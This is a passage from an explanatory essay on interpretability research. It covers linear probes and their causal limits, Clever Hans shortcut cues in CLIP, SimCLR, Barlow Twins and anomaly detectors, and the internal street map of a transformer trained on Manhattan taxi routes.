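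Nelson and colleagues also tested a large network trained on microscope images of cells, where differences between batches of experiments can hide biological effects. They trained a classifier to recognise cells in which researchers had altered the gene MTOR, then tested it on new batches. With the original activations, the chance that it ranked a random altered sample above a random unaltered one was 66.3%. Rescaling the activations with PCA raised this to 69.0%, and adding ICA raised it to 70.5%. With a random rotation instead of ICA, it was 67.9%. The gain is small, but it seems to come from finding a better rotation.

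Their paper distinguishes two properties. A representation is *statistically identifiable* if every training run gives nearly the same one, up to a simple change such as a rotation. It is *structurally identifiable* if every run also recovers the factors that produced the data. A representation can have the first property without the second, just as clusters can be stable but wrong.

Other recent work still needs an assumption, but a different one. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) assumes little about how the factors are distributed and relies on independence in how they produce the data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) also adds a condition, which it calls functional orthogonality. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) lists what positive results typically rely on, including labels, the order of events in time and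 restrictions on how the data arose. Some of these are easy to check, since anyone can see whether images come from a video. But we cannot tell from the balls alone whether $G$ or $H$ made them, so an assumption that favours $G$ has to come from knowledge about balls.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe can test whether a network represents size, even if no single unit stands for it, by searching all the units at once. The researcher collects activations for a few thousand images with known sizes, finds the weighted sum of activations that best predicts size, and tests it on images not used in the fitting. Researchers have used probes to look for many kinds of information, including a word's part of speech and, in a model trained on taxi routes, a street map.

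A probe still works when the variables are rotated. In the ball example, $0.71u + 0.71v$ equals $s$, so a probe can read size perfectly from the mixed variables. But probes need labels, so, like the search for the cat unit, they can find only properties that somebody has thought of and labelled.

A flexible probe may also learn the property by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) tests for this with language models by giving every word a random category, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Cat" might be in category 3 and "run" in category 7. A probe can predict these categories only by memorising them. If it gets 97% on parts of speech and 95% on the random categories, its high score on parts of speech is weak evidence about what the language model represents. In the experiments, simple probes, such as weighted sums, usually left a larger gap between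 the two scores than more complex probes that were about as accurate on the real task.

Even a good probe shows only that the information is present in a network's activations. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this by removing features from models' activations. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output far more often than removing the same number of random features. Removing features that only the probe used changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

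Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network trained to count black shapes in simple images. They found mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded from its activations and what affects its answer. The network divides an image into patches and computes a list of activations for each patch, plus one for the whole image, which it uses to produce the answer. They trained probes to read the total count from the patches that contained a shape. They also copied activations between images, for example by replacing the activations for a square that was alone in its image with those for the same square in an image with two shapes.

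In the last layers, probes read the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, yet copying the activations for that one square changed the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, though only in one small network with artificial pictures. Someone relying on the probes alone would have concluded that the patches mattered most in the last layers, where changing them made no difference.

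## Image similarity and defect detection: right answers for the wrong reasons

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans answered arithmetic problems by tapping his hoof, and a commission of experts apparently vouched for him. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions whose answers they did not know. Hans failed, because he had been picking up subtle cues from the questioner's posture.

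Machine learning researchers call it a *Clever Hans effect* when a model reaches a correct output through an irrelevant cue. One image classifier recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures had a copyright tag, and nobody could have detected this from its accuracy alone.

That classifier had learned from labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in networks trained without labels. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025, but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint. The effect could do more damage in unsupervised networks, because developers build many different classifiers on top of one network. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from the team's own institute, BIFOLD, calls such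 networks a "single point of failure".

### How networks learn which images are similar

The team studied three well-known image networks: SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP. Each learns to give similar representations to things that belong together, but what counts as belonging together differs between the networks.

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR. It makes two altered copies of every photograph by cropping a random part, distorting the colours and blurring the result. Training makes the representations of two copies of the same photograph more similar, and those of copies of different photographs less similar. Researchers call this *contrastive* learning. If copy $i$ has copy $j$ as its partner, the penalty is

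$$-\ln \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)},$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two representations that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The number $\tau$ controls how much differences in similarity matter. With two photographs there are four copies, so each copy has one partner and two strangers. If the similarity is 0.9 to the partner and 0.4 to each stranger, and $\tau$ is 0.5, the fraction is 6.05/(6.05 + 2.23 + 2.23) = 0.58 and the penalty is 0.55. A language model's penalty for guessing the next word works the same way, with the correct word in place of the partner.

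The alterations determine which cues can solve this task. Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that the distribution of colours alone was enough to tell photographs apart. A network could therefore match the copies by colour without learning anything about the objects. Distorting the colours makes this harder. When the researchers increased the distortion from an eighth of its usual strength to full strength, the accuracy of a simple classifier built on the network rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The distortion weakened an irrelevant cue that the researchers had anticipated, but other cues could remain.

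Barlow Twins also uses two altered copies but does not push different photographs apart. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, compute the correlation $C_{ij}$ between output $i$ for the first copies and output $j$ for the second copies, across a batch of photographs. The network minimises

$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. The first part is zero if every output responds to both copies in the same way. The second part discourages outputs from duplicating each other. If a network had two outputs and both simply recorded brightness, all four correlations could be 1. The first part would be 0, but the second would be $2\lambda$.

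CLIP learns from pictures and the text that accompanies them. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million such pairs from the internet and trained an image network and a text network together. Training raises the similarity between each picture and its own text and lowers the picture's similarity to every other text in the batch. Each batch of 32,768 pairs had over a billion possible combinations of picture and text, of which only the original pairs were correct.

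Kauffmann and colleagues count CLIP as unsupervised, which is debatable. Radford and colleagues note that four similar earlier projects each described their method differently, as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. Nobody wrote the captions to train CLIP, and there was no fixed list of categories. But a caption often names what is in the picture, so people did provide information beyond the pixels. By that standard CLIP is weakly supervised, and its faults are less direct evidence about learning without labels than the faults of SimCLR and Barlow Twins.

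### Splitting a similarity into parts

Most methods for explaining a network require someone to choose which output to explain. This is easy with a classifier, because one output stands for "horse" and a researcher can ask which pixels raised it. An unsupervised model may instead output a representation made up of 2,048 numbers, none of which has a name. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* that without labels there is no principled way to choose among them.

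They therefore combine all the numbers into one. If $f(x)$ is the representation of picture $x$, they define a score for any other picture $\tilde{x}$,

$$g(\tilde{x}) = f(x) \cdot f(\tilde{x}),$$

where the dot means multiplying matching activations and adding the products. Existing methods can then explain the value of this score at $x$ itself.

Suppose a picture shows a truck and a printed logo, with strengths $t$ and $l$. A small network computes two activations, $t + l$ and $2l$. If both strengths are 1, the representation is (2, 2), and the score is

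$$2(t + l) + 2(2l) = 2t + 6l.$$

The truck contributes 2 and the logo contributes 6, and nobody had to say what either activation means.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on a SimCLR network and two autoencoders, one for handwritten digits and one for heartbeat recordings. Masking the parts of the input with the largest contributions moved the representation much further than masking random parts. They also compared networks trained on the same digits for different tasks, such as removing noise or filling in missing areas. The networks' heat maps, which mark the pixels that contributed most, had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.44, so what a network relies on depends considerably on its training task.

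Kauffmann and colleagues used a method called BiLRP, from Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*. It explains why two pictures have similar representations by splitting their similarity into contributions from pairs of regions, one from each picture. Take two pictures like the one above, each with the representation (2, 2). Their similarity is 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8, and it splits up as follows:

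| | Truck in picture 2 | Logo in picture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truck in picture 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logo in picture 1 | 1 | 5 |

Each logo adds 1 to the first activation and 2 to the second, so the pair of logos contributes 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Both pictures show a truck, so it is correct to rate them as similar, but most of the similarity comes from the logos.

In a deep network the contributions are harder to calculate. BiLRP builds on *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which starts with one activation and divides it among the units of the layer before, according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. BiLRP does this for every activation in both representations, multiplies the results for each pair of pixels and adds up the products. Eberle and colleagues prove that, in a simplified kind of network, the parts add up exactly to the similarity. *Interpretable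 Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey that also covers BiLRP on text, describes the calculation as essentially a linear approximation. Two pictures of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, so Kauffmann and colleagues merged pixels into patches and left out contributions close to zero.

### Chest X-rays

The team first simulated a problem from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals had few X-rays of infected patients. It pooled 2,597 X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had gathered between 1992 and 2015, so none showed COVID-19, with a second collection from GitHub. The GitHub collection, compiled from many sources, had 342 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 193 of other people.

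The team fed these images to PubMedCLIP, a model that *Does CLIP Benefit Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain* (2021) introduced by training CLIP further on medical images. *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) reports that this extra training used over 80,000 captioned images. The team then trained a simple classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations to recognise COVID-19.

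The test set had 70 X-rays with COVID-19 and 70 without. The classifier got about 124 of the 140 right, an accuracy of 88.6%. It made no errors on the 45 NIH images, all of which were without COVID-19. But it wrongly reported COVID-19 in about 10 of the 25 GitHub images without the disease, a false-positive rate of 40%. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 60%, but even 20% would be a serious problem for a diagnostic tool.

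The pooled data made it easy to get a good score for the wrong reason. A rule that called every GitHub image COVID-19 and every NIH image healthy would have labelled 115 of 140 images (82.1%) correctly without using any information from the lungs. The actual classifier did only slightly better.

BiLRP showed that pairs of COVID-19 images had similar representations largely because of text printed on both. Heat maps of the classifier highlighted the same text. The classifier counted markings in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19. Most of the negative training examples were NIH images, which had similar markings. The negative images from GitHub had different markings, which may explain why the classifier so often misclassified those images. According to BIFOLD, PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP.

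Anyone who knew where the X-rays came from could have found the false positives by comparing the two collections. BiLRP needed neither the source of an image nor a particular diagnostic task, but it didn't establish how many of the errors the text caused. Removing the suspected cue, as Pfungst did, is more direct. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of similar problems in recordings of patients' speech, cites an experiment that instead removed the proper cue by covering the lungs in X-rays. Some COVID-19 classifiers performed just as well, so they must have relied on something else.

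### Trucks and fish

Kauffmann and colleagues could change the suspected cue in ordinary photographs and count the mistakes. They used eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a simple classifier on each network's representations and compared the results with those of a network trained on labels from the start. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

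| Network | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity between two garbage trucks to a logo in the lower left corner of both photographs. It highlighted the trucks themselves for SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The team then pasted a similar logo into all 400 test photographs of trucks. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, or 18 photographs, while the other networks' accuracy barely changed. CLIP's classifier now made 78 mistakes, and in 43 of them it labelled another kind of truck as a garbage truck. This is good evidence that the logo caused the extra mistakes.

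The preprint's supplement describes CLIP as the worst performer on these altered photographs, but its table shows CLIP is slightly more accurate than Barlow Twins and much more accurate than SimCLR. Someone choosing among these three networks by accuracy would pick CLIP even if every photograph had a misleading logo.

The fish results are harder to interpret. Some kinds of fish are photographed mostly in the hands of the anglers who caught them. In these photographs, BiLRP highlighted the people rather than the fish. CLIP responded to faces, and the other two networks responded to bodies. To test the effect, the team selected the photographs with people in them and reweighted the kinds of fish so that a person's presence no longer indicated the kind. Barlow Twins' score fell by 7.5 points and SimCLR's by 3.6.

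But SimCLR did no better on the photographs without people. All four networks did worse on both subsets than on the whole collection. Splitting the collection cannot cause this alone, because the accuracy for the whole must lie between the accuracies for its parts. Some of the drop must therefore come from the reweighting, which can also lower accuracy by giving more weight to fish that are hard to tell apart. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse on photographs with people than on those without.

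The pattern of mistakes is more convincing. When the SimCLR and Barlow Twins classifiers misidentified a fish in a photograph with people, they chose one of the six kinds of fish most often photographed with people more than 70% of the time. The network trained with labels did so 55.4% of the time.

### A defect detector that missed more defects in better pictures

*Anomaly detection* looks for items that differ from normal ones. Factories use it because defects are rare and can take new forms, so pictures of flawless products are easier to collect than pictures of every possible flaw. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector, D2Neighbors, which compares a new picture pixel by pixel with stored pictures of flawless items. Its anomaly score is roughly the sum of the squared differences between the new picture and the most similar stored ones. The detector reports a defect if the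 score exceeds a threshold.

On five products (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood), the detector missed only 4% of defects. Heat maps showed that most of the score came from the defects, but some came from the background. To find out why, the team rewrote each picture as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and then converted it back. This leaves the score unchanged but lets LRP assign part of it to each pattern. Most of the background's contribution came from very fine patterns, such as wood grain and individual toothbrush bristles.

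The team then changed how the pictures were shrunk before the detector received them. The original method kept some pixels and discarded their neighbours, which left a lot of fine noise. The new method blended neighbouring pixels and gave smoother, better pictures, but the share of missed defects rose to 26%.

As a made-up example, suppose the pictures have 10,000 pixels, and grain makes each pixel of a flawless board differ by 1 from the closest stored picture. The board scores 10,000 × 1² = 10,000. A scratch that changes 20 pixels by 10 each adds about 20 × 10² = 2,000, so a scratched board scores about 12,000. A threshold of 11,000 separates the two, although five sixths of the scratched board's score comes from the grain. Smoothing the new pictures, but not the stored ones, might halve the grain's contribution to 5,000. The scratched board would then score about 7,000 and pass as flawless.

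Lowering the threshold to 6,000 would fix this example. Real users can also recalibrate, but only if they notice the problem, and the detector gives no warning when it stops reporting defects. Kauffmann and colleagues also object that users would have to repeat such corrections for every task and every change in conditions.

More sophisticated detectors can have the same weakness. PatchCore compares features from a pretrained neural network instead of raw pixels. A detector that finds every defect and raises no false alarms has an *F1 score* of 1. With the smoother pictures, PatchCore's average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and its score for toothbrushes fell from 0.89 to 0.64.

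### Is the method or the data to blame?

In supervised learning, researchers usually blame the Clever Hans effect on the data, such as the copyright tags on the horse pictures. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that in unsupervised learning the effect comes less from the data than from the learning method.

Their best evidence comes from the defect detector. They kept the pictures the same and changed only the power to which the detector raises each difference. In the example with the scratched board, the plain differences add up to 200 for the scratch and 10,000 for the grain. Raised to the fourth power, they add up to 200,000 and 10,000, so the grain matters much less. In the results, too, higher powers reduced the damage. With the smoother pictures, the F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.74 for plain differences, from 0.92 to 0.80 for squares and from 0.91 to 0.83 for fourth powers.

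In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion with three other detectors. They scored each detector out of 100 on how well it recognised defective items, then subtracted a score for how closely its heat map matched the defect people had marked. One detector based on a deep network scored 96.4 for recognising defective toothbrushes, but only about 20 for matching the marked defects. The detectors went wrong in different ways on the same pictures. When a bottle had a large contamination in the middle, an autoencoder's score came mainly from fine details near the edge, because it could reconstruct the contamination more easily than the normal pattern there. The researchers compare this to the horse Clever Hans, which could not have learned arithmetic from any number of worked examples. Averaging the three detectors'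 scores reduced the mismatch, although the deep network alone still recognised more defects.

The argument is weaker for the similarity networks. CLIP relied on the logo and SimCLR did not, but they differ in training data as well as method. CLIP was trained on web pictures with captions, and SimCLR on ImageNet photographs without captions. The network trained with labels also learned from ImageNet, but its labels included the kinds of fish in the test, so unlike SimCLR it was trained to recognize them.

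There is also direct evidence that the choice of training data affects what a model learns. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned pictures. Text appeared in 54.6% of the pictures, and about 15% of all caption words were also printed in the picture. The researchers then used the same method to train new CLIP models on different selections from this collection. Models trained on captions that repeated the printed text became good at spotting text but lost most of their general ability to recognise what pictures show.

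The two explanations are compatible, because CLIP's objective rewards any cue that links a picture to its caption, and printed words are such a cue only if captions repeat them. LAION-2B's data also partly reflect the method, since its creators used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with low similarity. Lin and colleagues found that CLIP gave higher scores to pictures with text, so this filter probably favoured captions that repeat the printed words.

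The team attributes the SimCLR and Barlow Twins results to cropping. A person in the middle of a photograph is likely to appear in both of the crops the network is trained to match, so it can match them without representing the fish. This is plausible, but the preprint does not test it by training the networks with different crops.

### Removing the cue

Kauffmann and colleagues tried to repair the unsupervised networks so that every classifier built on them would benefit. In an early layer of CLIP, they looked for the *feature maps* (sets of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in a picture) that responded most to text. Removing five of these maps raised accuracy on trucks with a logo from 80.5% to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original photographs stayed at about 85%. Removing twenty also closed the gap between the two sets, but accuracy on both was 81.2%, lower than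 with five removed.

To repair the defect detectors, the researchers blurred every picture, both before training and in use. D2Neighbors then had an F1 score of 0.94 on the original pictures and 0.93 on the smoother ones. PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96, both higher than before the repair.

These are good results, but the team knew which cue to remove, and the tests used that same cue. The preprint reports no fix for the X-ray or fish cases. The fish case might be harder to fix, because if SimCLR represents fish poorly, removing its response to people would not improve how it represents fish.

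*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that neither scaling up nor self-supervised training inherently removes misleading cues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes Clever Hans effects as common in safety-critical medical tasks. *Model Science* (2025) cites Kauffmann and colleagues' results as one reason to test models in the specific settings where people will use them.

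### Which cues are legitimate?

A heat map shows which parts of a picture contributed to an output, but not whether they should have. One of the eight kinds of truck was the police van, which often has the word "police" on its side. A heat map could highlight that word as it did the logo on the garbage trucks, but the word is a good reason to call something a police van. Deleting CLIP's response to text might remove both cues.

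The answer can also depend on the task. A person holding a fish is useful evidence for a website that sorts anglers' holiday photographs, since people catch some kinds far more often than others, but it is useless to a biologist with an underwater camera. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge that detecting people may help with many other tasks, so removing this ability from a network that thousands of developers share could worsen its performance on some of those tasks.

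Even for a single task, experts may disagree about what information a model should use. Suppose the text on an X-ray shows that it was taken at the patient's bedside. Patients who cannot walk to the X-ray room are usually more seriously ill, so the text is evidence about their health. One doctor might want the model to use this information, while another might object that the hospital already knows where the patient is and wants to know what is in the lungs.

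Even knowing where a cue is may not be enough to judge it. On the wooden boards, a highlighted area could mean that the detector was responding to a scratch or to the grain around it. The team needed the wave patterns to tell the two apart, and then pictures in which people had outlined the real defects.

*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) describes detecting such shortcuts as well established but removing them as still an open challenge. Its removal experiment imitated human oversight by supplying a mask that showed exactly where the misleading watermark was. This works when everyone agrees that the watermark is irrelevant. With the bedside X-ray, the two doctors would have to settle their disagreement before anyone could draw the mask.

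## A model of Manhattan taxi routes: outputs and internals give different verdicts

Researchers can check a model trained on Manhattan taxi routes against a known map of the possible turns at each corner, whereas doctors may disagree about which parts of an X-ray a model should use. Two teams have done this with the same taxi model. One looked mainly at the routes it produced and concluded that it had not recovered the street map, while the other found an accurate map in its activations.

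### Nearly every turn was legal

New York publishes the pickup and drop-off points of taxi rides. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, connected these points with routes through a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination, a series of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and an end marker. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in a route. They did not give the models coordinates or a map.

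The team made three training sets. The first contained shortest routes, the second contained routes that were shortest after the team randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third contained 91 million random walks from the origin to the destination.

All three models did very well on the usual tests. The turn they rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes produced the shortest route 97% of the time.

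Vafa and colleagues use a version of the game Connect-4 to show how little a high rate of legal moves can prove. Two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. Suppose a program ignores the game and picks a column at random. On a board with 1,000 rows, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of possible positions in which no column is full is

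$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

Every guess is legal in all of these positions, so the program looks almost perfect even though it stores nothing about the board. With the usual six rows, the share would be only $(6/7)^7$, or 34%.

Guessing works less well in Manhattan, where the average intersection has exits in about two of the eight compass directions, so a random guess would be legal about 27% of the time. The taxi models had clearly learned something. But many intersections have the same exits, so a model can name a legal turn without knowing which one the taxi has reached.

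### Looking more than one turn ahead

Telling two game positions apart can take several moves. Suppose the first column of a Connect-4 board has room for one disk in one position and three in another. Dropping one disk there is legal in both positions, but dropping two in a row is legal only in the second. Vafa and colleagues based two tests on this idea.

The *compression* test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so the model should accept the same ones. The researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every step a probability above 1%.

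The *distinction* test takes two routes that end in different situations and finds continuations that are legal after the first route but not after the second. *Recall* is the share of these that the model also accepts only after the first route. *Precision* is the share of continuations the model accepts only after the first route that are in fact legal only after that route. The random Connect-4 program accepts every continuation in every position, so its recall is zero.

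| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model almost always told different situations apart, but it failed to treat identical ones alike about half the time.

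The researchers also drew the map implied by this model's routes. They generated routes for 6,400 pairs of origin and destination, and an algorithm traced each one, adding a false street only when no real street could fit the route. The resulting map included streets that the model labelled northwest but that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To test whether random errors could explain this, the team randomly changed directions in correct routes at the same rate as the model made errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

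Detours also led the models to produce invalid routes. The researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated lowest, always keeping the destination reachable. When each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. The random-walk model's routes were all still valid at 10%, but only 51% were valid at 75%.

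Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". This is correct by their definition, under which a model recovers a map only if it accepts every legal route and no others. MIT's news article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reported that the model gave directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city". That is a claim about the model's internals, and the study's only check of them suggested otherwise. A probe identified the current intersection from the random-walk model's activations with 99% accuracy.

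### The map in the activations

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activations. For each intersection, they averaged a layer's activations over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections, which gave one direction in activation space per intersection. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they picked the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method located the taxi correctly at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

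To test whether the model uses this information to choose its moves, the researchers picked pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but by different moves. For example, the destination might be north of A and east of B. With the taxi at A, they subtracted A's direction from the activations and added B's. If the model relies on the encoded position, it should now go east. In 200 such cases, the model made the right move for B 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the researchers used random intersections. In a larger test, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of 4,202 intersections.

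The researchers also tested whether the model represents the streets connecting intersections. They inserted one intersection's direction into otherwise averaged activations, gave the model a move, and recorded which of 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The direction that grew most matched the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. In another test, they trained probes to predict where each move leads. These probes identified the next intersection 89.2% of the time from intersections left out of the training, compared with 0.03% when the answers were shuffled.

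A printed map with a quarter of its streets wrong would be useless, but the artificial conditions of the first street test probably caused some of the model's errors. In a smaller model, the top-five score on this test fell from 59.3% to 32.2% late in training, while the street probes' score rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat success on the first test as good evidence that a model encodes a street, but they don't treat failure as evidence that the street is missing.

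The model also has what the researchers call a goal compass, a plane in activation space that encodes the bearing of the destination. When they removed it, the model still followed the streets, with at least 99.5% of its moves legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

### Losing the taxi's position

Beckmann and colleagues trace the model's illegal turns mainly to errors about the taxi's location. The directions that represent intersections overlap, which is called superposition, so a signal for one intersection partly activates others. The angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees.

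Suppose the taxi is at A, and B's direction is 48 degrees away from A's. If the position signal for A has strength 500, B's reading is 500 × cos 48° = 335. Noise from other activity would have to make up the difference of 165 before B looked like the current position. If the signal for A drops to 170, B's reading is 114 and the difference is only 56. The researchers often measured noise of about this size.

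Confusing two intersections is often harmless, because those with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions in the model's internal representations. If the model confuses intersections A and B, and the taxi can go north or east at A, it can probably do the same at B. The model also tracks the taxi's recent positions, which helps it recover. But as the signal weakens, the model can confuse A with less similar intersections, where the legal moves may differ.

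The signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such positions are rare in training, where a typical ride starts nine moves from its destination, and they make up only 0.1% of positions on new rides comparable to the training ones. The routes used to reconstruct the map typically started 32 moves away. When Beckmann and colleagues generated rides similar to those routes, such positions made up 5.4% of the total but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal turns.

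They sorted 1,681 illegal turns by the activations just before each turn, then removed the noise while keeping the signal for the true position.

| Activations before the illegal turn | Share of illegal turns | Reduction in illegal-turn probability without noise |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong but similar intersection was strongest | 25% | 80% |
| The right intersection was strongest, but others affected the move | 24% | 90% |
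| A wrong and dissimilar intersection was strongest | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up and stop was active | 16% | 74% |

Most of the remaining illegal turns were unlikely random draws, in which the model had given all illegal turns together a probability below 0.1%. Strengthening the true position signal also reduced the probability of an illegal turn, by 56% in the first group and 75% in the third. When the researchers repeated the edits on rides with detours, random edits of the same size reduced it by at most 9%.

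These edits depend on the researchers knowing where the taxi is. In a final experiment, they used that knowledge after every move to add the correct intersection's direction. The share of ordinary test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. Failures therefore fell by about two thirds on ordinary rides, but only by a quarter with detours and a third on the compression test. Some of the remaining failures may be position errors that the edit is too crude to repair, but others may have different causes, especially on detours.

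The model usually represented two routes to the same intersection as ending in the same place, despite what the test suggests, and its low compression scores came from errors on the long continuation. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The model failed the test on 94 pairs, but in all 146 its activations at the end of both routes identified the correct intersection. The researchers then kept a set of routes fixed and moved only the destination. The score was 0.983 for destinations one to four moves away and 0.167 for destinations at least 61 moves away.

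### How much the outputs left open

Beckmann and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour alone does not reveal its mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A driver may try to turn into a street that does not exist because their map is wrong, or because they have a good map but have lost track of which corner they are at. Vafa and colleagues' control with random errors did not rule out the second possibility, because a lost driver's mistakes are not random and tend to be turns that would be legal somewhere else.

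In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks, one with feedback between its units and one in which signals pass along a chain. At a chosen delay, the two give the same outputs for the same inputs with exactly the same probabilities, so no number of input-output tests can distinguish them. Recording a single inner unit for about 17 trials gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer. The problem also occurs in trained networks. Across ten training runs of one language model, versions with similar accuracy used one, two or at least three attention heads (components that move information between words) for the same task.

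The taxi model's outputs left less uncertainty than this suggests. Anyone could have moved the destination closer and checked the outputs, without looking at the model's activations. The nearly perfect compression score on short trips would have suggested that the model recognises places but has trouble with long journeys. The original tests were misleading partly because of the trips they used.

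A system can also perform well with an inaccurate internal model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied systems that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a cart with a pole that must be swung upright. Each system includes a model that predicts the results of its actions. Some systems did well although these predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps, because other learned parts compensated. When the researchers removed those parts from one system and planned with its predictions alone, performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks with camera images as input.

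Their study also shows how a probe can mislead. When they made a constructed system's predictions of the next state noisy, its performance fell, but probes still read the current state perfectly. Beckmann and colleagues' street tests are therefore important, because they check where a move leads as well as where the taxi is.

The internal check relied on a complete map of Manhattan, and few real cases offer anything comparable. The researchers needed to know the taxi's true position at every step to calculate the average activations for each intersection, which they could not have done for a model of an unmapped city. Their study also covers a world with a fixed number of places, where the same move from the same place always has the same result.

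The good map appeared only with random-walk training. In the two models trained on shortest routes, the same method identified 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, so the first team's verdict fits these models better. But the size of the gap depends on the method. In a separate experiment on one of these two models, a trained probe identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averages. Yet edits based on the averages changed the model's move as intended in 35.5% of cases, compared with 20.5% for edits based on the probe.

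Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar effect of training on four-by-four grids of places. They erased the activations for all past directions at different layers. When they did this at layer 8 or later, a model trained on random walks could still complete long loops perfectly, so by then it had stored its position separately from the directions. Models trained to find shortest routes kept relying on the directions through all 12 layers.

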